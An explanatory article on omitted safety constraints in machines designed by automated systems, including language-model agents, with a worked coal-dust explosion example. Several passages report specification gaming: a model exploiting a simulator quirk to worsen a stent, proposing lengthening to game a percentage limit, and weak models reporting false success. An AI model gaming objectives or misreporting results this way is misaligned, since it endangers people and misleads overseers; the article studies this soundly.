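# Missing safety constraints in machines designed by AI

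## How an automated system designs a machine

An automated design system is software that proposes designs for a machine, either by searching through many candidates or by generating them. It works from a specification, which is everything its users tell it about what they want, including the quantity to improve, the limits, the operating conditions and the tests. The system can produce a dangerous design even if the software has no errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose a mining company asks for a machine that cuts coal at the lowest cost per tonne, and the system returns one that floats on a cushion of air, which blows coal dust into a cloud that can explode. The machine does its job but endangers everyone near it, and nothing in the specification ruled it out.

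### The design loop

Most of these systems run a similar loop. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop in enough detail to follow each step. The part in that paper is a magnesium stent, a small tube of zigzag metal struts that holds a narrowed vessel open. A balloon expands the stent inside the vessel by bending the struts at their crowns, the turns of the zigzag. Magnesium alloys stretch poorly, so whether the stent is damaged depends largely on the strain in the crowns.

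The loop starts from design variables, the numbers the system may change. The stent has about 1,650 of them, from the width of the struts down to tiny bumps on the edge of a single crown. Everything else, including the number of rings and crowns, stays as a person drew it.

The next part is the objective, the quantity that the system tries to make as large or as small as possible. For the stent, the system tries to minimize Q, a strain value that only the six most strained of the 60 crowns exceed.

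Constraints are conditions that a design must meet to be acceptable, whatever its score on the objective. After expansion the stent must keep an inner diameter of at least 21.249 mm and must not have shortened by more than 1.3605 mm. It may contain at most 229.19 cubic millimetres of metal. In symbols, the task is to

minimise f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i,

where x is the list of design variables, f is the objective, and each gᵢ measures how far a design oversteps one limit. For the diameter limit, g(x) is 21.249 minus the inner diameter in millimetres, which turns positive as soon as the stent is too narrow.

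The wording of a limit also matters. In early trials, the language model proposed lengthening the stent, which reduces shortening as a percentage without making the stent any better, so the researchers set the shortening limit in millimetres.

A simulator then scores each candidate. For the stent, it divides the design into about 37,000 small elements and computes how they deform, which takes about two hours. If that is too slow, engineers can train a predictor on earlier runs to estimate the simulator's result. Both methods account only for the physics included in the simulation. The two-hour model leaves out crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto its balloon. In a fuller model, the worst spot on one of the earlier designs had 63% less damage at full expansion than the original's worst spot. However, that design needed about 16% more force to crimp, and no limit had been set on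 crimping force.

In the search step, the system uses the scores to propose new candidates, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, proposed the stent designs, with a budget of 15 simulations. It reduced Q by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, while meeting every limit. The winning design was within 0.003 mm of the limit on inner diameter. This is normal for an optimiser, which can use any room left within a limit to improve the score.

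Human engineers iterate too. The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes the usual practice in most technical fields as trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Someone standing next to a prototype will notice a cloud of dust even if they hadn't planned to measure dust, but an automated loop feeds back only what the simulator computes.

In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) doubt that the person who accepts an automated system's design will catch everything. They warn that the system may ignore "latent requirements", which seem too obvious to state, and that people tend to trust automated output (automation bias). They also expect oversight to loosen as errors become rarer, making each remaining error more likely to get through. Their paper is a perspective article, not an experiment,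 and the nearest evidence it cites concerns programmers who are overconfident about the security of code written with AI tools. The reviewer of a machine design faces a harder version of the same problem, because a missing requirement leaves no wrong number to spot.

### Hazards, risks and safeguards

Safety engineers have fairly standard terms for describing missing safety constraints. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adapts an international standard to define harm as injury to people, such as a worker's hand crushed in a press, or damage to property or the environment.

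A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Safety*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning in software products, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot may well hit no one, but a collision is possible, and engineers try to eliminate that possibility through the design.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The National Academies contrast a reactor meltdown, which is rare but catastrophic, with a car crash, which is far more frequent but less severe. No machine has zero risk, so engineers consider a machine safe when its risk falls below the level society tolerates for that use. That level is different for an airliner than for the same aircraft in military service.

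A safety constraint is a constraint meant to prevent or limit a hazard. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park et al., 2026) includes one in a brief for the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle: the frame must withstand at least 1.5 times the load of a simulated rollover before it buckles. The brief also requires the main tubes to measure 25.4 mm across. The software treats both requirements as pass/fail tests on a number, and only a person reading the brief would see that the first is there to keep the driver alive.

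A safeguard is a feature of the machine itself that makes harm less likely or less severe. *Safety* uses the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's example of a pressurised tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, it may burst at a higher pressure and more violently. A valve that lets gas out early is a better safeguard, even if the walls are thinner. GE (2014) describes the Fairchild F330, a coal mining machine whose wet cutting heads help to keep dust down.

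A safeguard is hardware, whereas a safety constraint is a line in the specification. Nothing leads an automated system to include the hardware unless the specification has that line or the hardware happens to improve the score. Wet cutting heads, for example, need water and plumbing, so they may well count as waste when designs are scored only on cost per tonne.

### Four kinds of system

Topology optimisation is a method for deciding where to place material within a given space. The software divides the space into small cells, gives each cell a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid), and simulates the loads. It then moves material to the cells where it most improves the design objective. A common objective is to make the part as stiff as possible with a fixed amount of material. Engineers can add safety requirements as extra load cases, as limits on stress or buckling, or as regions that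 must stay solid. If nobody adds them, the software removes material that isn't needed to carry the listed loads. A bracket optimised only for a weight hanging from it can have almost no material to resist a knock from the side.

Shape optimisers, which are closely related, move the surface of an existing part. Starostina and colleagues ran an industrial shape optimiser called Tosca on the same stent with the same number of simulations. Its target was to reduce the peak stress on the surfaces it could move. That stress fell by 39%, but strain built up in fixed patches next to those surfaces, which the target did not cover. Tosca improved Q by 10% and then made no further progress. The result clearly illustrates how a target can improve while the part gets worse elsewhere. It is weak evidence about the program's limits, because the researchers used its standard settings and concede that an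 expert with a different set-up might well succeed.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, alters and recombines them at random, scores the offspring and breeds from the best. It needs only a score from the simulator, so it suits open questions such as how many legs a robot should have. A safety requirement can disqualify a design outright or enter the objective as a penalty term, which worsens the design's score for an unwanted property. A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty. If the simulation contains no people, designs cannot lose points for hitting them.

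Designing from scratch can be very fast. The engineering institution IET reported that in 2023 researchers gave an algorithm a one-line request for a robot that could walk across a flat surface. The algorithm started with a block about the size of a bar of soap. Running on a laptop, it took nine tries and 26 seconds to design a three-legged robot full of holes that could walk half its body length per second. The method doesn't use evolutionary search, but it also starts without an existing design. The University of Vermont contrasted this freedom with AI systems that can only mimic what humans have made before. However, starting from scratch can also leave out the guards and safety margins that people added to older designs after things went wrong.

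Generative models trained on past designs learn the statistical patterns of existing machines and produce new examples that resemble them. MIT's *To excel at engineering design, generative AI must learn to innovate* reports a comparison of three such models on bicycle frames. The first, optimized only for resemblance, produced realistic frames that performed no better than existing ones, and some were heavier and weaker. The second, also optimized for performance, produced some lighter, stronger frames, but others had parts that overlapped in physically impossible ways. The third added explicit design constraints and gave the best results, with frames that were physically possible.

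A generative model can therefore pick up safe design from its training examples without anybody writing down a safety requirement. This protection is weak because the model copies the look of a safe frame and not the reason for it. The researchers point out that a small disconnect in a frame can weaken it badly while barely changing its statistical similarity to a sound one. Once users reward the model for performance, they also push it away from the designs whose safety it had copied. From then on, the safety requirement has to be in the training objective, in the constraints or in a check on the output.

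### Language-model agents

The fourth kind has changed most in the past year. A language-model agent writes code or data files that computer-aided design (CAD) software turns into a solid shape. The agent then has the shape simulated, reads the results and revises the design. *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that turns a concept in words into an optimised model. The system also writes and runs its own simulation code, so it both designs the machine and decides how to test it.

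A safety requirement can enter through the request, through automatic pass/fail checks, or through the model's general knowledge, a route the other three kinds lack. Starostina and colleagues tested how much that knowledge contributes. Given the original stent's results in a single call, the model proposed a sensible change to the struts, which lowered Q by 7.5%. When the researchers sent the same numbers without the physics, the model exploited a quirk in how the simulation held the stent in place, which gained nothing and made the stent shorten 66% more. General knowledge therefore seems to help, at least when the model has information about what it is designing. An agent told that it is designing a coal cutter could in principle mention dust explosions without being asked, though it may not.

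Son and colleagues gave agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 a set of 50 engineering briefs, including the vehicle frame. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement. In the longest run, with repeated simulation feedback and over an hour per brief, GPT-5.5 met every requirement of 9 briefs.

Later in 2026, *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues) tested four newer models on designing 46 kinds of working mechanism, including clamps, winches, door latches and alarm clocks. Between them, the models solved 34, and the team 3D-printed and assembled several prototypes, including a two-digit counter and a gravity timer. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved only five of the 15 most complex tasks. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't show how fast the models are improving, but these systems now produce some mechanisms that work.

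Zhang and colleagues varied the testing available to GPT-6 Astra. With only the written requirements, it solved 1 of the 46 tasks. Access to a simulator raised that to 8, and a full set of tests for every required function, with a diagnosis of each failure, raised it to 22. When Astra chose its own tests for an alarm clock, it checked the timekeeping and the striker separately but never ran the full sequence of setting, triggering and stopping the alarm. Most of its success therefore depended on someone else deciding what to check, and the same is probably true of avoiding hazards.

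People also still define much of the design problem. Starostina and colleagues deliberately did not let the agent set up the simulation, because when they had language models write a set-up for a simple bar, the weakest models accepted set-ups that measured the wrong thing and reported success. Zhang and colleagues focused on whether a mechanism performs its function and did not consider production cost or regulatory requirements. This scope is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means that a clamp can pass by closing, holding and releasing as the task demands, even if its handle traps the user's fingers.

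## What an omitted constraint is and why optimisation exposes it

A clamp that traps its user's fingers can meet every line of its specification, and so can a mining machine that fills a tunnel with dust. In both cases, nobody wrote down the condition that would have prevented the harm. Simple notation helps show when a missing condition does harm and when it makes no difference.

### The formal definition

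As in the stent example, the system minimises f(x) subject to the listed constraints gᵢ(x) ≤ 0. The people who will own the machine, operate it or stand near it also need it to meet some unlisted conditions, hⱼ(x) ≤ 0. For the clamp, h could be 25 minus the gap in millimetres between the closed handle and the frame, so that h turns positive when a finger no longer fits. The problem these people would like the system to solve is to

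minimise f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i and hⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every j.

An omitted constraint is a safety constraint that is missing from the specification but that the people concerned would insist on if asked. They may not have thought of it before. Most people have never considered the gap behind a clamp handle, for example, but hardly anyone would hesitate over the answer if asked about it.

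If the best design under the listed constraints, A, also satisfies every h, the omission has changed nothing, because A beats every other design that meets the listed constraints, including those that also meet the unlisted ones. If A breaks one of the h's, that constraint would have been binding, meaning that the system would have had to choose a different design if the specification had included it.

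Adding the constraint h can only remove candidates, so the best score with h is never better than the best score without it. Omitting h therefore leaves the best score the same or better, and someone who reads only the scores has no reason to suspect that a constraint is missing.

In practice, two clamps can tie on score even though only one leaves room for fingers, and the choice between them is then arbitrary. A search that stops early can also return an unsafe design even when the true optimum is safe.

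Most safety constraints also depend on the machine's surroundings. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a system state that leads to an accident when combined with particular worst-case conditions around the system. On this definition, h depends on both the design x and the conditions e, so the requirement becomes h(x, e) ≤ 0 for every e in the operating envelope, the range of conditions, states and uses in which the machine ought to be safe. A crane's design brief that limits tipping only in still air omits most of the constraint, even though it mentions tipping.

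*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) has useful terms for describing this gap. The "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, here f with all the g's and h's. The "design specification" is what the designer writes down, here f with only the g's. The "revealed specification" is what the system then does, and an unnoticed omission may first become visible there.

### Similar faults with different causes

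Several other faults can also end in a dangerous machine, and they need different repairs.

A safety requirement can be in the specification and still be overridden if it is written as a penalty term with too little weight. *4.8 Optimization*, a section of an online AI textbook, calls penalty terms soft constraints. Suppose the brief for a packing robot adds one second to the cycle time whenever the arm passes within half a metre of a worker. A path that passes close to the worker once and saves three seconds still scores two seconds better. The engineers can at least see the penalty, and can raise it or replace it with a hard limit. Dobbe's broader complaint is that objective functions tend to absorb many risky scenarios without stating any of them.

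A badly chosen measure also differs from an omitted constraint. The brief for a hand drill might limit vibration at the motor housing, although the user holds the handle. A design with a heavy housing and a light handle that shakes badly would pass. Somebody did think of this hazard, so the fix is to move the sensor to the handle.

Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a specification but not its intent. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The floating mining machine differs from the arm because it does cut coal cheaply, as the company intended.

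These labels overlap. A bad measure makes gaming more likely, and Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly enough that some readers would count omitted constraints as gaming too. In practice, if a machine does its intended job but hurts someone in the process, a missing constraint is the more likely explanation.

A simulator error makes the built machine behave differently from the simulated one. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but exploited a bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. Rudner and Toner point out that such tricks usually become obvious well before deployment. By contrast, a simulation of the finger-trapping clamp can be perfectly accurate, and the prototype will work exactly as predicted. A design can also have both a simulator gap and an omitted constraint. In one stent design, neither the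 two-hour simulation nor the limits covered crimping force.

Deliberate sabotage can leave a brief looking the same as an honest omission would. A technician who wants a lift to fail could delete the minimum braking force, and the brief would read as if its author had forgotten about brakes. The remedy is to control who can edit the brief, since a longer list of hazards wouldn't stop someone from deleting lines. Rudner and Toner note that harm can also come from a designer who is merely indifferent to it. If the buyer is a mining company that doesn't care about a constraint, the constraint can still count as omitted, because the people concerned include the miners as well as the company.

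### Why unmentioned variables go to extremes

An omitted constraint makes an unsafe design possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that optimisation makes one fairly likely. When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

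Optimisation often pushes an unmentioned variable to an extreme when that variable competes with the objective for something scarce, such as money, weight, space or power. If a variable has no effect on the score, like the colour of a clamp, optimisation doesn't push it in either direction. Suppose a grinder has a steel guard, and the brief is to fit the most powerful motor within a weight limit. Each gram taken off the guard can go into the motor and improve the score slightly. The score doesn't include the protection lost, so the search continues until it reaches another listed limit or the guard has zero thickness. Human designers do this too. Some carmakers, for example, reinforced only the side of the car that a crash test struck.

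In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) says that a fixed objective is acceptable only if we can reasonably suppose that people can specify the relevant human objectives completely and correctly within the machine's scope of action. This condition is much easier to meet when that scope is narrow. An optimiser that moves metal around inside a bracket can affect only a few things that people care about. A system that also decides how a mining machine moves, cools itself and gets rid of waste can affect many more, including some outside the machine.

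*Governing AI Agents* quotes another version of the argument, in which Russell says that one of the most common patterns is to leave "something" that "you do actually care about" out of the objective.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) refers readers to a paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for the mathematics. Their theorem is easier to follow after a small example.

### A budget split between output and dust control

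Suppose a mining machine has a budget of 10 to divide between output, s, and dust control, d. Its true value to the people concerned is √s + √d, so each extra unit of either adds less value than the one before. The specification includes only output, so the system maximises √s.

| Output s | Dust control d | Score √s | True value √s + √d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
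| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The system spends the whole budget on output, which gives a true value of 3.16. The best split is 5 and 5, where an extra unit is worth the same on either side, and the true value is 4.47. Down the table, the score keeps rising, while the true value rises and then falls. Moving the last unit from dust control to output adds only 0.16 to the score and loses 1.00 in dust control, but the system still moves it because its objective doesn't include that loss.

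Even a crude constraint helps a lot. If the specification requires d to be at least 1, the system chooses s = 9 and d = 1. The score drops by about 5%, but the true value rises to 4.00, which recovers nearly two thirds of the loss. A weak penalty term helps much less. If the objective includes dust control at a tenth of its proper weight, the system maximises √s + 0.1√d and allocates about 0.1 of its budget of 10 to dust control. The true value is then 3.46, which recovers less than a quarter of the loss.

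### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) generalises this example. In its model, a person's utility U depends on L attributes of the world, and U is continuous and increases with each attribute. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also increases with each attribute, so raising any attribute uses up some of the resource. Each attribute has a minimum value.

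The person gives a robot, meaning any AI agent, a proxy objective that covers only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step to increase the proxy's value until it reaches its maximum. If there is no maximum, the value keeps growing.

Their first result is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then improve, so the state would not be final. This is why dust control ends at zero in the toy case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since a floor can be tolerable.

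Their main theorem is that, for any level of utility u, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or below if an unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. This holds for every continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it covers, whichever attributes the person leaves out. The theorem requires the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u to be compact, for every u. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction must lead to something either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, with a few technical conditions, guarantee compactness.

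Loss in the toy case is limited because dust control can't go below zero, so the true value stops falling at 3.16. The true value of a real machine also has a minimum, but it can be very low, as when an explosion kills everyone in the tunnel. A mining company could sensibly set u to the value of having no new machine at all. If an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough to take the total below u, the company would have done better to keep its old equipment.

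The model's assumptions only partly fit machine design. The robot in the model optimises completely, whereas the agent that redesigned the stent had 15 simulations. The robot also faces only physical limits, while a real specification usually contains some safety constraints. In the model, a safety constraint raises an attribute's minimum value, as the requirement that d be at least 1 did in the toy case. The assumption that every attribute competes for the same limited resources often fails too, because some changes make a machine both cheaper and safer. The theorem is therefore best read as a description of where strong optimisation leads when nothing else intervenes, and it gives no estimate of how often real design systems get there.

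Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are also cautious about this earlier work and consider it unclear whether the catastrophic scenarios it points to are easy to avoid. Most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, are benign, and people can typically fix them by changing the objective.

Marklund and colleagues still expect the danger to grow with ability, and they prove that it does under stated conditions. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent acts at random, it is unlikely to do much damage, since even getting a change accepted takes considerable skill. Similarly, a random assembly of parts can't mine coal and raises little dust. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still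 produce something valuable. The toy case behaves the same way if the search starts with 1 unit on output and stops at 5. However, a search based only on √s can't identify 5 as the stopping point.

### When an omission does no harm

Many omissions are harmless because the missing constraint is slack, meaning the chosen design meets it with room to spare. The specification for a hand clamp doesn't need to limit surface temperature, since nothing in a clamp gets hot. Every specification leaves out thousands of conditions like this, and listing them would be a waste of time.

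Slack depends on the design as well as the requirement, though. If steel becomes more expensive, the optimiser may thin a guard that used to be thick enough. Better software can have the same effect. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight error in the specification that a poorer one would never find. A company could therefore use the same brief safely for years and get a dangerous machine from it after a software upgrade.

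Omitting a safety constraint can also be harmless when improving the objective improves safety too. Suppose a company wants a cheaper robot arm, and a lighter arm is cheaper because it uses less metal. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg moving at 1 metre per second carries 2 joules of energy into a collision. At half the mass and the same speed, it carries 1 joule, so the cheaper arm is gentler even though the company didn't ask for that.

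Whether safety and cost move together depends on what else the system can change. If the objective also includes cycle time, a lighter arm lets the system raise the speed. At 2 kg and 2 metres per second, the arm has 4 joules of kinetic energy, twice as much as the original, because the higher speed adds more energy than the lower mass removes. Anyone who relies on safety and cost moving together should check that they do so over the whole range the system may search.

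### What a precedent design protects

Human engineers often leave requirements out of specifications, yet most of their machines are reasonably safe. This is partly because they usually work from a precedent design, an existing type of machine that already meets many unstated requirements. For example, an engineer who updates an old clamp keeps the gap behind the handle, which leaves room for the user's fingers, without having to think about why it is there.

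This protection extends only to designs close enough to the precedent. Suppose the precedent meets an unlisted constraint h with a margin m, and that h changes by at most K for each unit of change in the design. Every design within a distance m/K of the precedent then satisfies h too. If the old clamp has a gap of 35 mm and fingers need 25 mm, the margin is 10 mm. If each millimetre of change to the handle closes the gap by at most 2 mm, then any change of up to 5 mm leaves enough room for fingers. Larger changes have no such guarantee. Replacing the clamp's screw with a strong spring could end the protection immediately, because the handle might now snap shut.

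Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't discuss precedent designs, but two of their results follow similar logic. If the robot holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, a gain on a suitable proxy is also a gain in true utility. Without that restriction, a small enough improvement on the proxy still raises true utility if the proxy covers the attributes that matter most at the margin and the robot wastes nothing. In the toy case, with 1 unit on output and 9 on dust control, a little more output is worth about three times as much as a little more dust control. An optimiser that maximises only output therefore helps at first, and starts to do harm only after it passes 5 units on each.

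Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of attributes. An engineer who adapts an existing machine preserves some of them by leaving most of the machine unchanged. The stent researchers did something similar when they fixed the number of rings and crowns. Even so, one redesign was harder to crimp, so staying close to an existing design isn't a complete safeguard.

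Basing a machine on an earlier design also protects people only if the new machine keeps the features that made the earlier one safe, and designers may not know which features those are. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, for example, lacked hardware interlocks that its predecessors had. A system that designs from scratch inherits none of these features.

The bicycle is a hard case for this argument, because the new design was much safer than the one before it. In the 1870s, the usual bicycle was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, whose pedals turned the front wheel directly. Builders who wanted speed made that wheel as large as the rider's legs allowed. A wheel 1.4 metres across covers about 4.4 metres per turn of the pedals, but it puts the rider high and almost over the axle, where a stone in the road can throw him over the handlebars. The safety bicycle of the 1880s drove the back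 wheel through a chain. With a gear ratio of 2 to 1, a wheel half the size covers the same distance per turn, and the rider sits low between the wheels.

The high-wheeler precedent offered no protection against the worst hazard, and a design that stayed close to it would have kept the danger. It fits Russell's pattern quite well, because builders pursued speed and the height of a fall grew until it reached a physical limit, the length of the rider's leg. A precedent contains fixes only for hazards that people noticed and knew how to remove.

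But the safety bicycle also had a chain and sprocket that could catch a trouser leg or a finger. The high-wheeler had no chain, so it met the requirement to avoid this hazard without anyone stating it. Builders who copied their list of hazards from the older machine would have missed this hazard.

The claim about precedents should therefore be only that novelty removes one reason to believe a machine meets requirements nobody has stated, so somebody has to check them afresh. Novelty doesn't make a machine dangerous, and it can remove hazards that small changes never would. The builders of the safety bicycle also had falls in mind, as its name suggests. An automated system optimising only for speed and cost might have lowered the rider to save weight, but the danger of falling wouldn't have affected the choice.

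### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave the main reason to doubt that anyone can write a complete list of constraints. His qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs in order to succeed. For example, a rowing boat will take people across a river unless it leaks, its oars are missing, or someone has chained it to the bank, and one can always think of more exceptions.

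Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes the same difficulty with robotic cars, where programmers who try to list every goal and preference inevitably end up with an incomplete list. Omitted safety constraints are also harder to notice. Everyone aboard knows if the boat leaks because the crossing fails, but a machine with a missing safety constraint may succeed at its task for months before it hurts anyone.

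Contracts have similar gaps. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) compares an incompletely defined objective to the principal-agent problem from economics, in which someone delegates a task to an agent who may not act in that person's interests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list some reasons contracts stay incomplete, including honest mistakes and the cost of working out and writing every clause. They see counterparts in AI, where designers make errors, some valuable things are hard to measure, and engineering time is expensive. Most of these reasons would apply to a machine brief even if its author could, in principle, list everything.

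Marklund and colleagues describe a related limit in terms of information. If a designer sends the system a message of k bits, the resulting objective can contain at most k bits of information about what the designer wants. Under their conditions, a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent would need an impractically long message. This is a serious worry for an agent that can rearrange much of the world, but much less so for a program that shapes brackets. One response, inverse reward design, has the system treat its stated objective as evidence of what people want rather than as a complete description.

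A safe machine needs only the constraints that would change its design, and for a clamp there may be just a few. Adding every possible precaution has drawbacks too. Quanta Magazine reports that very cautious self-driving cars brake so often that they make passengers sick. The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh has often been stuck in San Francisco behind a car that has stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. But the important constraints depend on the design, so engineers can't be sure which ones they need until the system has proposed a machine.

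## The floating mining machine worked through

Suppose the system returns the coal cutter that floats on a cushion of air. Nobody appears to have built such a machine, so its dimensions and the state of the mine are illustrative. The limits for dust and gas come from published experiments and US mining rules.

### Why floating scores better

The machine has a mass of 20 tonnes, and its cushion is 4 m wide and 5 m long. A fan pumps air underneath, and the air escapes through a 2 mm gap around the edge. The cushion carries the whole weight, so its pressure above that of the surrounding air is the weight divided by the area:

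p = 20,000 kg × 9.81 m/s² ÷ 20 m² ≈ 9.8 kPa

That is only about a twentieth of the pressure in a car tyre, but the air still leaves fast. With an air density ρ of 1.2 kg/m³, the speed of the escaping jet is

v = √(2p/ρ) ≈ 128 m/s

or about 460 km/h. The edge is 18 m long, so the gap has an area of 0.036 m². The stream narrows as it passes through, and engineers allow for this with a discharge coefficient, here 0.6. The flow is then 0.6 × 0.036 × 128 ≈ 2.8 m³/s. Multiplying pressure by flow gives a power of 27 kW for a perfect fan, or 39 kW for one that is 70% efficient.

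To roll instead, the machine has to overcome the resistance of the floor. A resistance coefficient of 0.1, which is plausible for soft or broken ground, means that keeping the machine moving takes a force equal to a tenth of its weight. At 2.5 m/s, rolling therefore needs 0.1 × 196 kN × 2.5 m/s ≈ 49 kW. Floating uses about a fifth less power, so a system that scores designs on travel energy will select the floating design.

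The advantage is fragile, because the fan's power rises in step with the gap:

| Gap | Airflow | Fan power | Cheaper at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.4 m³/s | 19 kW | Floating |
| 2 mm | 2.8 m³/s | 39 kW | Floating |
| 3 mm | 4.1 m³/s | 58 kW | Rolling |
| 5 mm | 6.9 m³/s | 97 kW | Rolling |

The fan needs its 39 kW even when the machine hovers on the spot, so rolling takes less power below about 2 m/s. A mining engineer would probably object that a floor soft enough for rolling to need 49 kW is far too rough for a 2 mm gap. A flexible skirt might follow the bumps, but a simulator that assumes a flat floor can't show whether it would. The rest of the example assumes that the skirt works, because the machine has to leave the ground to blow dust about.

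### A fault that the score would reveal

The machine has to push against the coal to cut it. On the ground, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, it can push with up to 98 kN before it slides. When it is floating, it has almost no grip, and a cutting force of 20 kN would accelerate it backwards at 1 m/s².

Unlike the hazards below, this functional fault lowers the score. The simulated machine cuts hardly any coal, so its cost per tonne rises sharply, and the search either drops the design or repairs it. One simple repair is to lower the machine onto the floor for cutting and float it only between cuts. The repaired version works and scores well, but whenever it moves, it still blows air at 128 m/s across the floor of a coal mine, and the score doesn't account for that.

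### How the jets make a dust cloud

Mining constantly produces fine coal dust, which settles on the floor, walls and roof. Harris and Sapko, in *Floor dust erosion during early stages of coal dust explosion development*, estimate that air starts to lift a layer of coal dust at about 4.0 m/s. Both worked on mine explosions at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research body. Singer (1976), in *Dust Dispersal by Explosion-Induced Airflow*, found that larger quantities of coal and rock dust lifted at between 5 and 30 m/s. The jet leaves the cushion at more than four times the top of that range. It slows as it drags still air along, but would have to lose about 97% of its speed to drop below 4.0 m/s.

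A coarse simulation could easily miss this. In a roadway 6 m wide and 2 m high, the fan's 2.8 m³/s gives an average air speed of only 0.23 m/s. An engineer who checked that average would expect a gentle draught and could miss the thin sheet of fast air along the floor.

Now suppose the coal dust on the floor is 0.2 mm thick, with a density of 500 kg/m³ as it lies. Each square metre of floor then holds

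0.0002 m × 500 kg/m³ = 0.1 kg, or 100 g.

If the jets lift all the dust and it spreads evenly through the 2 m height of the roadway, the cloud contains 100 ÷ 2 = 50 g per cubic metre of air.

In *Coal dust explosibility*, Cashdollar reports how much dust an explosion needs. He blew Pittsburgh coal dust into a 20-litre steel chamber and set off an igniter with about as much energy as a book of matches. The flame didn't spread below about 80 g/m³, the minimum explosible concentration in the chamber. In an experimental mine with a 152 m dusted zone, the minimum was about 60 g/m³.

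The illustrative cloud is therefore slightly too dilute to explode on its own. A 0.24 mm layer would bring it up to 60 g/m³, and nobody controls the thickness of settled dust to within 0.04 mm. If the dust rises only to waist height, its concentration doubles to 100 g/m³. But if the jets clear only the 4 m strip under the machine and the dust spreads across the full 6 m, the average falls to 33 g/m³.

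The threshold also depends on how fine the dust is. It was 130 g/m³ for Cashdollar's coarsest Pittsburgh sample, but only 65 g/m³ for one with every particle smaller than 75 micrometres. Cashdollar found no upper limit for coal dust, which still exploded at more than 4,000 g/m³, whereas methane stops being explosive when there is too much of it for the available air.

### What a little methane adds

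Methane seeps out of coal as machines cut it. Kissell's *Facts About Methane That Are Important to Mine Safety* gives methane's explosive range as 5% to 15% of the air by volume. Methane and coal dust add up as fuels, so a mixture of them can explode even if there is too little of either to explode alone.

In a later chapter of Kissell's handbook, Cashdollar and Michael Sapko describe the relationship as roughly linear. If coal dust alone needs a concentration of L to explode, then with m per cent of methane in the air the mixture needs only about

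L × (1 − m/5).

In their example, L is about 100 g/m³. With 2% methane, the limit drops to 60 g/m³, and with 3.5% it drops to 30.

By the same rule, the floating machine's 50 g/m³ dust cloud becomes explosive at 0.83% methane if L is 60 g/m³, as in the experimental mine. According to Kissell's handbook, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the US mine regulator, requires methane at working coal faces to stay below 1.0%. The mine could therefore comply with its methane limit while the machine filled the roadway with an explosive mixture. With the laboratory value of 80 g/m³, the cloud would need almost 1.9% methane to become explosive. The rule is only approximate, and so are these percentages, but the 1.0% limit clearly leaves less margin once there is a dust cloud in the air.

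### How a mine explosion spreads

Most coal dust explosions start when a pocket of methane ignites near the coal face. The blast lifts dust from nearby surfaces, and the flame ignites it. The burning dust heats and expands the air, which lifts more dust further along, and the cycle continues as long as there is fuel.

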